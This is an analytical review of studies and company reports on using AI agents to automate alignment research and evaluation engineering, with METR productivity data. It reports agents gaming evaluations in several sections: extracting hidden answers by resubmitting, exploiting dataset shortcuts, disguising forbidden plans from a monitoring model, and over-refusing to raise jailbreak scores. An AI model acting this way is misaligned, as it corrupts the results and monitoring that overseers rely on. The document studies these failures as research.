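*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) gave agents the open problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves.

In the experiment, a small model labels the training data and gets some of the labels wrong. A model eight times larger trains on those labels and should end up more accurate than its teacher. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

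PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would reach 80% with correct labels but reaches 75% with the teacher's, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on this problem for five days, each in its own sandbox, and shared findings and code through a forum. The models being trained had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The agents reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23.

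That comparison somewhat favors the agents. The researchers only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and worked a combined 800 hours. The agents could also submit predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked, so they were in effect using the test set to choose between methods, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the 0.97 probably comes from that selection.

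The best method also worked on new kinds of data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives its PGR as 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. Another method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, which could easily be noise. Anthropic's summary describes the method used in this trial as the agents' most effective, but the technical write-up gives its PGR as 0.78. The researchers made only one attempt, and they suspect that they elicited the model's own preferences poorly.

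The agents cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. In the mathematics data, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so the student didn't need the teacher. In the coding data, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. They also worked out some hidden answers by changing one prediction, resubmitting and checking whether the score went up. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

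The researchers had tried hard to prevent this, for example by balancing right and wrong answers at each level of difficulty. Even so, they used only the chat data for the main search, because the other two datasets allowed the agents too many shortcuts. Testing on harder problems of the same kind didn't expose the shortcuts, because they worked there too. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

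### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten failures that other researchers had already learned to measure: sycophancy, deception, hallucination, power seeking, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking, concealing uncertainty, complying with jailbreaks (requests worded to get past a model's safety training) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output). For each failure, they picked a small open model that showed it (two to seven billion parameters) and three to five benchmarks to use together.

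A run on one failure goes like this:

1. Four agents survey the literature and write up each method they find as a recipe.
2. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 each choose a training method and describe it in a short paper before they see any results.
3. A monitoring model reads the code. It rejects a method that uses benchmark data, copies a stronger model's behaviour or differs from the description in the paper.
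4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result to a shared leaderboard.

The agents repeat steps 2 to 5 for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stop rising. For each benchmark, the score is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

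The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. Suppose training raises a model's scores from 0.40, 0.50 and 0.70 to 0.70, 0.75 and 0.76. The shares are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, so the overall score is about 0.37, close to the ordinary average of 0.40. If another method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third, the ordinary average is 0.60 but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent can't win by improving only some of the benchmarks.

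Chen and colleagues added three more checks. The first is a hidden benchmark that tests for the same failure in a different setting, and the operating system prevents the agents from reading it. For deception, the agents tested their methods on MASK, which measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, and the hidden benchmark was DeceptionBench. The second check disqualifies methods that clearly make the model worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. The third is an audit with Petri, in which one model invents conversations to test another.

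### Results on small and large models

The top method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, closing 26% to 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. The selected methods also did better in nearly all the Petri audits and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results are stronger evidence of transfer than those of the weak-to-strong study.

Some of these gains came with losses in other abilities. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the failures. A developer would probably not ship a model that had become ten points worse at following instructions. The capability check uses only 200 to 300 questions per test, so it usually misses drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues therefore describe the check as ruling out a collapse and claim only that the methods "largely"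 preserve capability, a qualifier that Anthropic's summary omits.

Few of the ideas were new. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique that other researchers had published. The agents in the open-ended research projects also relied on existing ideas, which is partly why their papers failed. Existing ideas were enough here because the literature contained workable remedies and the agents could try many versions of them.

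Cheating was less of a problem than in the weak-to-strong study. The researchers found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and none of these became a reported result. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewing model. The agents usually revealed such plans in their written reasoning, so monitoring might work less well with a model that didn't.

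Chen and colleagues also tested a case closer to what a developer would want, in which a weaker model helps align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. Its best dataset had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. However, the 65% was measured with Petri, the same tool whose scores Sonnet 5 was optimising, and Anthropic's own alignment training presumably had many aims besides these ten failures. The result shows that an agent can raise this score quickly and with little data, but it doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace the company's alignment training.

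### The comparison with 28 researchers

For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea to propose a training method, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The team implemented each idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

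The researchers never saw a score, so they couldn't adjust anything. This matters a lot because the total was a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, and because a small change in settings might have let an idea pass the capability check. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, so an agent needed only a slight improvement to win. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to surpass the best human idea.

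The published figures can also make the agents' lead look larger than it is. Anthropic's chart for deception shows agents closing 85% of the gap and people closing 20%, but the 20% is an average over six researchers. According to the accompanying text, the agents' best method was 20% ahead of the best human proposal, so that proposal closed between 60% and 70% of the gap.

The two best methods for reducing deception were also similar. Both train the model to give the same answer under pressure that it gives when asked neutrally. The agent's version adds pairs of examples that differ only in whether they contain a true or a false statement, so that the model learns to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything. A person with access to the leaderboard might well have thought of this refinement.

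As Chen and colleagues point out, the agents' figure is also biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The best of four, about the number of ideas people submitted per failure, would be about one standard deviation above it. With around 200 questions per benchmark, that difference might be about five points. Luck therefore doesn't explain the agents' lead on deception, but it could determine which side comes out ahead when the scores are close.

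Chen and colleagues see this as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison between people and agents. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. A fairer test would give people the same benchmarks, computing budget and 48 hours of feedback.

The agents didn't seem to need human ideas to start from. Thirty runs that began with one of the researchers' proposals did about as well as 30 that didn't. Giving five agents five different proposals made their early attempts more varied, but this variety disappeared within about 20 methods. In the weak-to-strong study, by contrast, the agents got much further when each had its own vague direction to explore. Human guidance may help more on a problem without an established remedy, though the two studies also differ in many other ways.

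### What people had to do first

Before the agents could start, the researchers had to find benchmarks for each failure and decide whether to trust them. They read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark to check that the labels were right and that the model was showing the failure, not misunderstanding the question. They dropped benchmarks on which the small model scored above 0.9 or below 0.05. They also had to decide what counted as the same failure. For example, they treated lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different failures because a remedy for one might not work for the other.

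Choosing what to measure is part of an evaluation engineer's job. A sample of 25 examples is enough to catch serious faults but not small ones. A careful reader has a 93% chance of finding at least one wrong label in the sample if 10% of the benchmark's labels are wrong, but only a 53% chance if 3% are. The researchers had a big head start because other people had spent years building the public benchmarks.

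To test the effect of less careful measurement, Chen and colleagues scored agents on a single benchmark. A team working on prompt injection closed 70.9% of the gap on its benchmark. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, the winning method closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, so it made the model worse on the second.

A larger test on jailbreaks had the same result. Three teams, each with a different benchmark, proposed a total of 1,188 methods. Every team raised the score on its own benchmark, but its winning method had an average effect close to zero on benchmarks the team had never seen. On two of the three benchmarks, the agents could raise the score much further by making the model refuse almost everything. Methods that failed a separate check for excessive refusals closed 80% of the gap on HarmBench, compared with 29% for those that passed. One of the rejected models answered only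 6% of harmless requests.

The agents in these tests had the same engineering skill as those in the main experiment. The evaluation determined whether a method reduced the failure or only raised a score. Even with several benchmarks, a higher score didn't always mean a safer model. When the researchers audited four deception methods from different places on the leaderboard, one near the bottom had a Petri score of 8.1 (lower is safer), one in the middle scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. They saw a similar pattern for prompt injection, though four methods for each of two failures are too few to show how general it is.

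### One after the other, or both at once

If agents need a good evaluation before they can do this kind of research, alignment research can't be automated until the evaluation has been built. Chen and colleagues describe a similar division of labour: people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find methods, and people refine those methods. They also note that some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, so agents have nothing to optimise.

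Suppose a team of people needs two weeks to build and check an evaluation for a new failure, and agents then need 48 hours to find a remedy. The agents could work through about 180 failures a year, but the team would supply evaluations for only 26. Better tools for building evaluations would raise that number, but faster agents wouldn't.

However, the sequence applies to each failure separately, not to the whole field. Agents can work on deception today while people are still trying to measure other failures. Machine learning engineering depends on evaluations in the same way. The agents in PostTrainBench also needed target benchmarks, and their task was almost the same as the one in the Fellows study, with mathematics or function calling in place of deception. The claim of a shared schedule therefore looks about right for failures that already have good benchmarks.

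People may not always have to build the evaluation either. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes AutoBenchmark, a system in which a person states a benchmark's purpose in one sentence and an agent creates the environment, instructions, reference solutions and grading criteria. Other agents attempt the tasks, and the first agent uses their results to revise the tasks. A model not used in this loop then attempts them, which can show whether they are hard in general or only for the models whose results guided the revisions. If this works well, the evaluation still comes first, but it might delay the research by only a day or two.

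A language model also judges whether the finished benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, so people would still have to decide whether to trust that model's judgment. The models that judged Petri-style conversations barely agreed on how realistic the scenarios were. A model that is good at spotting broken tasks could still be a poor judge of validity.

Chen and colleagues expect alignment research to keep advancing, but perhaps more slowly than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get. Their agents could try many methods because each took only 30 minutes to train and the benchmarks ran quickly. Some alignment failures, however, may appear only after an agent has been working for days. If each result took two days, five agents would get five results in 48 hours instead of 150.

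### Convincing but wrong safety assessments

Bowkis and colleagues at UK AISI worry about research questions that no benchmark can settle. They imagine a developer that uses each generation of AI to study the next. People and agents together estimate how likely the new model is to be scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys the model, which then helps to assess its own successor. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such an estimate could be convincing but badly wrong even if none of the agents tries to sabotage the work.

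They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can reliably agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where experts can't easily say what makes an answer good. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus without being able to define one. The dangerous tasks are those that people systematically misjudge, because an agent that learns from people's approval will learn their mistakes.

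One such task is deciding what to conclude about alignment from a test. Researchers can't safely give a powerful AI the chance to cause a disaster and watch what it does, so they rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge how far those results apply to the real system, which is the problem of validity again, with much higher stakes.

The other task is combining evidence from studies that may share the same flaw. Suppose there is initially a 20% chance that a model is scheming, and ten studies all find nothing wrong. Each study would miss a scheming model half the time and would never flag a model that isn't scheming. If the studies are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about one in 4,100. If they all rest on the same assumption and succeed or fail together, they provide no more evidence than one study, and the chance is one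 in nine. These numbers are invented, but treating such studies as independent can leave researchers far too confident in an assessment even when every study in it was done correctly.

Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to catch, partly because training for approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which might reveal to the model that it is being tested. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, and they can produce more research than people have time to read.

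People currently write the metrics that agents optimise, as in both Anthropic studies. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to eventually write the metrics too, which is the part of the argument that matters most for evaluation engineering. A hidden flaw in an agent's metric would then carry over to all the research that relied on it, so a system like AutoBenchmark could speed up alignment research while making its conclusions less trustworthy.

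This claim rests on argument rather than experiment, and it mainly concerns systems more capable than today's. The shadow evaluations offer some support, since the agent on the persona project chose a poor measure and based a whole paper on it. But a human expert spotted that error fairly easily. Errors that experts miss would be stronger evidence, but they are by nature hard to collect.

### Replies, and research that nobody can score

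Chen and colleagues reply that their kind of research mostly avoids the problem, because they judge whether a remedy works by benchmarks chosen in advance. In an earlier version of the paper, they made the stronger claim that an objective benchmark made the decision, "not a fallible human". The newer wording is more accurate, because people still used their judgement to choose the benchmarks, and the paper's single-benchmark tests show how much depended on that choice. But checking a few dozen benchmarks is much easier than checking 1,601 methods, so this approach does reduce the problem for failures that people already know how to measure. It doesn't help anyone decide whether a model that passes all the benchmarks is safe, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that it does.

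In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith divides research by how people judge the results. The last column of the table below adds how agents did in the experiments described so far.

| Type of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment | What agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | Whether a metric improved | Lowering a model's rate of deception | Beat researchers who had no feedback |
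| Normal science | Whether experiments and data support it | Finding out whether a persona divides into separate traits | Wrote a paper that an expert rejected |
| Conceptual research | By thinking and arguing about it | Making the overall case that a system is safe | Not tested |

Research is conceptual, in this sense, if nobody can test it when they need to rely on it, as with much of philosophy. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it doesn't count because physicists could check its mathematics and its predictions.

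Carlsmith places most empirical alignment research in the middle row and thinks it should be about as hard to evaluate as physics, biology and parts of capabilities research. Alignment researchers have some advantages over physicists and biologists, since they can run experiments at computer speed and look inside the systems they study. Capabilities research also needs creativity and judgement, so developers have a strong commercial reason to solve the problems the two fields share. This supports a shared schedule for the middle row, although agents currently do badly at that kind of work in both fields.

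Carlsmith thinks empirical research could help developers automate conceptual research. Many automated empirical researchers could test ways for people to supervise work they can't easily judge. For example, they could hide subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether people find more of them with AI assistance. Wen and colleagues similarly hope that if agents found a general way for weak models to supervise strong ones, developers could use it to train agents on research that has no clear score. The failed trial on Claude Sonnet 4 suggests such a method is still some way off.

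Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this will be enough. A developer can train an agent on tasks that people can check and hope the ability carries over to harder ones, but can't confirm that it has without some way to check the harder tasks. Existing proposals for breaking a difficult judgement into easier ones also assume that the pieces are simple to put back together, which isn't true of ten studies that may share a flaw. Carlsmith agrees that a safety case is partly conceptual work. The disagreement is mostly about how much of that work developers will need before AI is good enough to help with it, and Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people could do most of it themselves.

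Both papers suggest experiments that could help with this. Bowkis and colleagues would give agents research problems that people have solved but are too recent to be in the models' training data. Carlsmith's hidden mistakes would also provide known answers. Collecting those problems, verifying the answers and keeping them away from the agents would be evaluation engineering.

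## Reports from organisations that use agents for this work

AI developers and evaluators use agents in their daily work, and some have published figures on this use. The figures cover real projects rather than tests, but most lack a comparison with the same work done without AI. Almost none separate evaluation engineering from other research.

### OpenAI

By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every one that people worked. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours in total than people. The company says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher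 a few days.

Hours and dollars measure only how much agents are used. An agent that spends all night on a dead end adds as much to both as one that finds a serious bug. OpenAI doesn't expect overall progress to grow as fast as these numbers. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had grown a lot since 2025, so agents may not be the main reason.

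The best evidence for a shared schedule is about debugging, which both jobs require. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its sessions.

Agents also succeeded more often at the tasks researchers gave them, but people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A model classified the attempts as successful or not, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome. That probably excludes much of the work that is hardest to check, such as deciding whether an evaluation is valid.

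OpenAI used a scheme from Epoch AI to sort the agents' output into types of work. Output of every type grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny share. This could mean agents plan badly or researchers prefer to do the planning themselves. The scheme puts training runs and evaluation runs in the same category, so it can't show whether one is ahead of the other.

In July, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol was prompted to find the right training configurations, choose GPUs, launch the training script and check that everything was running. Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, later explained that most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own post-training, so Sol had a working example to adapt to Luna before running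 the job. Liu thought this work would have taken two senior researchers perhaps two extra weeks, which is a large saving if he is right.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of research compute spent on internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, which means it started at 1% or less. On the company's internal index of AI research tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9%, compared with 41.7% for GPT-5.5. The cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra scored 56.3% and beat Sol on two of the four tests whose scores OpenAI published. The tasks include debugging, speeding up code, running experiments and improving another model, but OpenAI doesn't mention any that require building a new evaluation.

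OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that none of these models reached the "High" level for self-improvement. Chan and colleagues quote the definition of that level as an effect equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. By OpenAI's standard, the model that post-trained Luna was therefore not yet equivalent to such an engineer.

### Anthropic

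Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic was merging in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. It is also the source of the eightfold rise in code output that Kwa analysed. A high share of AI-written code doesn't necessarily save much time, because engineers may spend as long checking the code as they would have spent writing it.

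Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) reports the same problem in data from 718 firms. Coding agents made programmers more productive, but reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision, which limited the rise in output. Evaluation engineers may lose more of the gain, because someone has to read each grader carefully.

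In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%, but another copy of Claude judged which attempts succeeded.

Anthropic also tested research judgement, which agents lacked in the open-ended research projects. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn while investigating, for example, why a training run kept crashing or why a model scored poorly on a benchmark. It gave a model the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A copy of Claude, which was given the session's outcome, then compared the suggestion with what the researcher had done.

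Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Claude Mythos Preview won 64%. The test favoured the models because it used only moments where the researcher had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20%. The rise from 51% to 64% is still encouraging, because finding out why a score looks wrong is a large part of evaluation engineering.

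In its report, Anthropic discussed a hypothetical case in which setting direction makes up less than a tenth of the work but takes up most of people's time, because Claude does everything else. People might still make every directional decision in that case. The Decoder misread this as a claim that people are responsible for only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. Anthropic did not measure either percentage.

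If setting direction is 5% of the work and people can't do it any faster, Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup to 20 times. If AI already made 95% of the directional decisions, the limit would be much higher. Deciding what an evaluation should measure is one of these decisions.

The two companies' main figures fall into four kinds:

| Kind of figure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Count | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Over 80% of merged code written by Claude |
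| Internal benchmark | 16.2-point gain on its research index | Small training script sped up about 52 times |
| Model's verdict | Human help in over half of successful 4–8 hour tasks | 76% success on open-ended coding tasks |
| Staff estimate | Two researchers saved two weeks each on Luna | Four times as much output |

The counts are probably accurate but are the weakest evidence of progress. The staff estimates are closest to what we want to know but are the least reliable. Both companies also sell the products they are describing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, notes that Anthropic's report appeared as the company was preparing to go public. The companies publish some unflattering details, such as how often people had to intervene, but they choose what to release.

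### An outside check on Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks from August to October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

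METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have made growth about 1.7 times as fast as before.

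Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to protect information that could help other AI developers.

The assessment revealed that Anthropic's public and private statements differed. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that, in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but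 thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

AP (2026) summarised the finding by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's narrower claim covers only how fast the models improve at well-specified tasks. A benchmark index also can't show which employees became faster, such as whether the pretraining staff doubled their speed while the evaluation staff stayed the same.

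### Evaluators' own use of agents

METR (2026) also analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own technical staff, all from January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts of the work without AI. METR divided this estimate by the time the employee spent, which it measured by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. The ratios ranged from about 1.5 to 13.

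METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit on the real gain. The model's time estimates were usually longer than people's, and when several employees estimated their own time savings, all their estimates were lower than the model's. Employees also used Claude for work they would not otherwise have done. In a sample of eight code changes by one person, such work accounted for about 47% of the estimated time. The employee with the highest ratio ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly used one at a time.

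METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with Claude, at four times the usual speed, and four hours in meetings. Without AI, the day's output would have taken 20 hours, 16 of them coding, so the speedup is 2.5 times. If the researcher used to divide the day equally between coding and meetings, Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of only 1.6 times for that mix of work. The 2.5 figure is right only if the extra code is worth as much as the rest.

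METR used a model to read the study's 5,305 transcripts, as evaluation engineers often do. Few teams could read that many by hand. However, METR had only 34 human estimates to compare with the model's, and the model's estimates were typically off by a factor of two or three. That is accurate enough to distinguish a small saving from a tenfold one, but not a twofold saving from a fourfold one.

Other evaluators have said more about what they use agents for than about how much time they save. Apollo's partly automated evaluations and UK AISI's use of Petri suggest that both organisations find AI useful, but don't show how much faster their engineers have become.

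### Written skills and tools for agents

Companies that build products on language models also need evaluations, for example to find out whether a support chatbot answers their customers correctly. *Evals Skills for Coding Agents* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) provides written instructions for agents that help with this. Husain and Shankar have advised more than 50 companies and teach a course on evaluation. In their experience, evaluation tools often push people towards generic metrics and full automation before anyone has looked at the data. The assistants in the AWS study made a similar mistake when they filled their evaluations with token counts.

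One of the skills contains instructions for the agent to build a page for reviewing transcripts and to choose a varied sample of them. A person reads the sample, decides what counts as a failure and writes notes, which the agent then sorts into types of failure.

Another skill checks a language model that acts as a grader against human labels and corrects for its errors. The usual correction is

true pass rate = (observed pass rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

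where TPR is the share of good answers the grader passes and TNR is the share of bad answers it fails. Suppose the grader passes 70% of a chatbot's answers, with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.6. The true pass rate is then 0.3/0.5, or 60%. An agent can easily write this calculation, but it can't find the two rates without labels it can trust. If the labels come from another model, the correction may only reproduce that model's mistakes.

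Husain and Shankar don't report testing how much their skills help. The AWS study suggests that such instructions can help a lot, though it tested other skills and mostly measured whether the evaluations worked.

*smevals* (Willison, 2026) describes an evaluation tool that the programmer Simon Willison designed for agents to operate. The user tells a coding agent to read the tool's documentation and then build a set of tests. The agent writes the tasks and grading rules as a folder of short text files. The tool stores the tested model's answers separately from their grades, so if a grader turns out to be wrong, the user can correct it and regrade the old answers without paying for new ones.

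Willison's example asks models for haikus and checks whether each reply has exactly three non-empty lines. An agent could write this check in seconds, but three lines of nonsense would pass it. That's fine for a demonstration, but the score would be little help in choosing a model to write poetry. Willison spent more time defining terms such as "task", "run" and "check" than on any other part of the project. Once those definitions existed, an agent could do most of the building.

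### Felt speed and measured speed

METR's early-2025 trial is the best-known reason to doubt people's estimates of their own productivity. Sixteen experienced developers worked on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%) but believed it had made them faster, overestimating its effect by about 40 percentage points on average.

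The tools have improved a lot since then, so the 19% slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. METR tried to update this result in late 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, but both results were compatible with no effect. METR (2026) considers this second trial unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

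Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of the benefit of AI. For example, a developer might have eight tasks that take 5 hours each by hand and 4.5 with AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 with AI. AI halves the total time, from 80 hours to 40. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them by hand, the measured saving is only 10%. These numbers are invented, but one participant described avoiding tasks for this reason.

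In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR (2026) thinks value is the more relevant measure, since AI may save hours on a dashboard that nobody needed. METR's own staff reported the lowest gains of any group. They may have learned from the earlier trial to estimate cautiously, they may be too cautious, or AI may help less with their work. The last explanation would matter most here, because it could mean that AI helps less with evaluation work than with other technical work, but METR weakly favours the first.

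METR's newest method compares people using different AI models, so no one has to work without AI. In a pilot published in November 2026, METR gave participants eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) reports that those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. That is a 1.8-fold speedup over Opus 4.6, in addition to any speedup Opus 4.6 provides over working without AI.

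| Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Randomised tasks, 16 developers | 19% more time with AI |
| Late 2025 | Randomised tasks, 10 returning developers | 18% less time, not significant |
| Late 2025 | Randomised tasks, 47 new developers | 4% less time, not significant |
| January 2026 | Model's estimates from seven employees' transcripts | 1.5 to 13 times faster on work done with Claude Code |
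| Early 2026 | Survey of 349 technical workers | 3 times faster, 1.4 to 2 times the value |
| Published November 2026 | Randomised models, one fixed task | 1.8 times faster with the newer model |

The gap between felt and measured speed may have narrowed since 2025, but these results can't show that, because no later study measured both in the same people. METR could use the new method to compare the two jobs directly by asking some participants to speed up a training script and others to build an evaluation, and giving both groups the same two models. An evaluation has no running time to measure, so experts would have to judge its quality or check whether its score drops when someone plants a fault in the model being tested. If the newer model made the training work 1.8 times faster but the evaluation work only 1.2 times faster, that would be good evidence of a lag.

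### Metrics that could show a lag

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. Five come from experiments, two from staff surveys, three from monitoring daily work and four from company records. Chan and colleagues recommend three for comparing safety research with capabilities research: scores on AI research tasks, controlled comparisons of people and agents, and surveys of how much AI helps each team. Several others could be useful if companies reported evaluation work separately.

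| Metric | What could show evaluation work lagging | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Agents improve more slowly at building evaluations | Most existing tasks test software engineering |
| Comparison of people, agents and mixed teams | People still add more to evaluation work | Results depend on the people's skill |
| Staff survey by team | Evaluation staff report smaller gains | People misjudge their own speed |
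| Researchers' use of time | Evaluation staff spend more time checking AI's work | They may simply be more careful |
| Defects in AI-generated work | Graders have more faults than training code | Faults in graders are harder to find |
| Staff numbers by team | Evaluation needs more people for the same output | Budgets and priorities also change |

Surveys are the easiest place to start, because companies already run them. Anthropic could have divided the results of its poll of 130 people by team, although some groups would have been very small. Asking managers about the value of each team's work, as METR recommends, might give better answers than asking people how fast they feel they work.

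Chan and colleagues list evaluation as a separate category of compute use, but this figure would need to be combined with the number of evaluations built and the staff time they took. A company might use more compute on evaluation because agents are building many more tests, or because each test takes longer to run.

Defect counts come closest to measuring quality, but they only include the defects someone has found, so a team with poor reviewers could look as if it had excellent graders. A company could correct for this by planting defects. Suppose it hides 20 in agent-written graders, and reviewers find eight of them along with six real ones. If real defects are as easy to find as planted ones, there are probably about 15 real defects in total.

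Chan and colleagues warn that research might be almost fully automated and still depend on one task that only people can do. Metrics would then show a lot of automation while progress barely sped up. Even a full set of metrics could miss the most important change, because the values would hardly change when AI learned the last task. In evaluation engineering, that task could be judging validity, which may take up only a few hours of a project.
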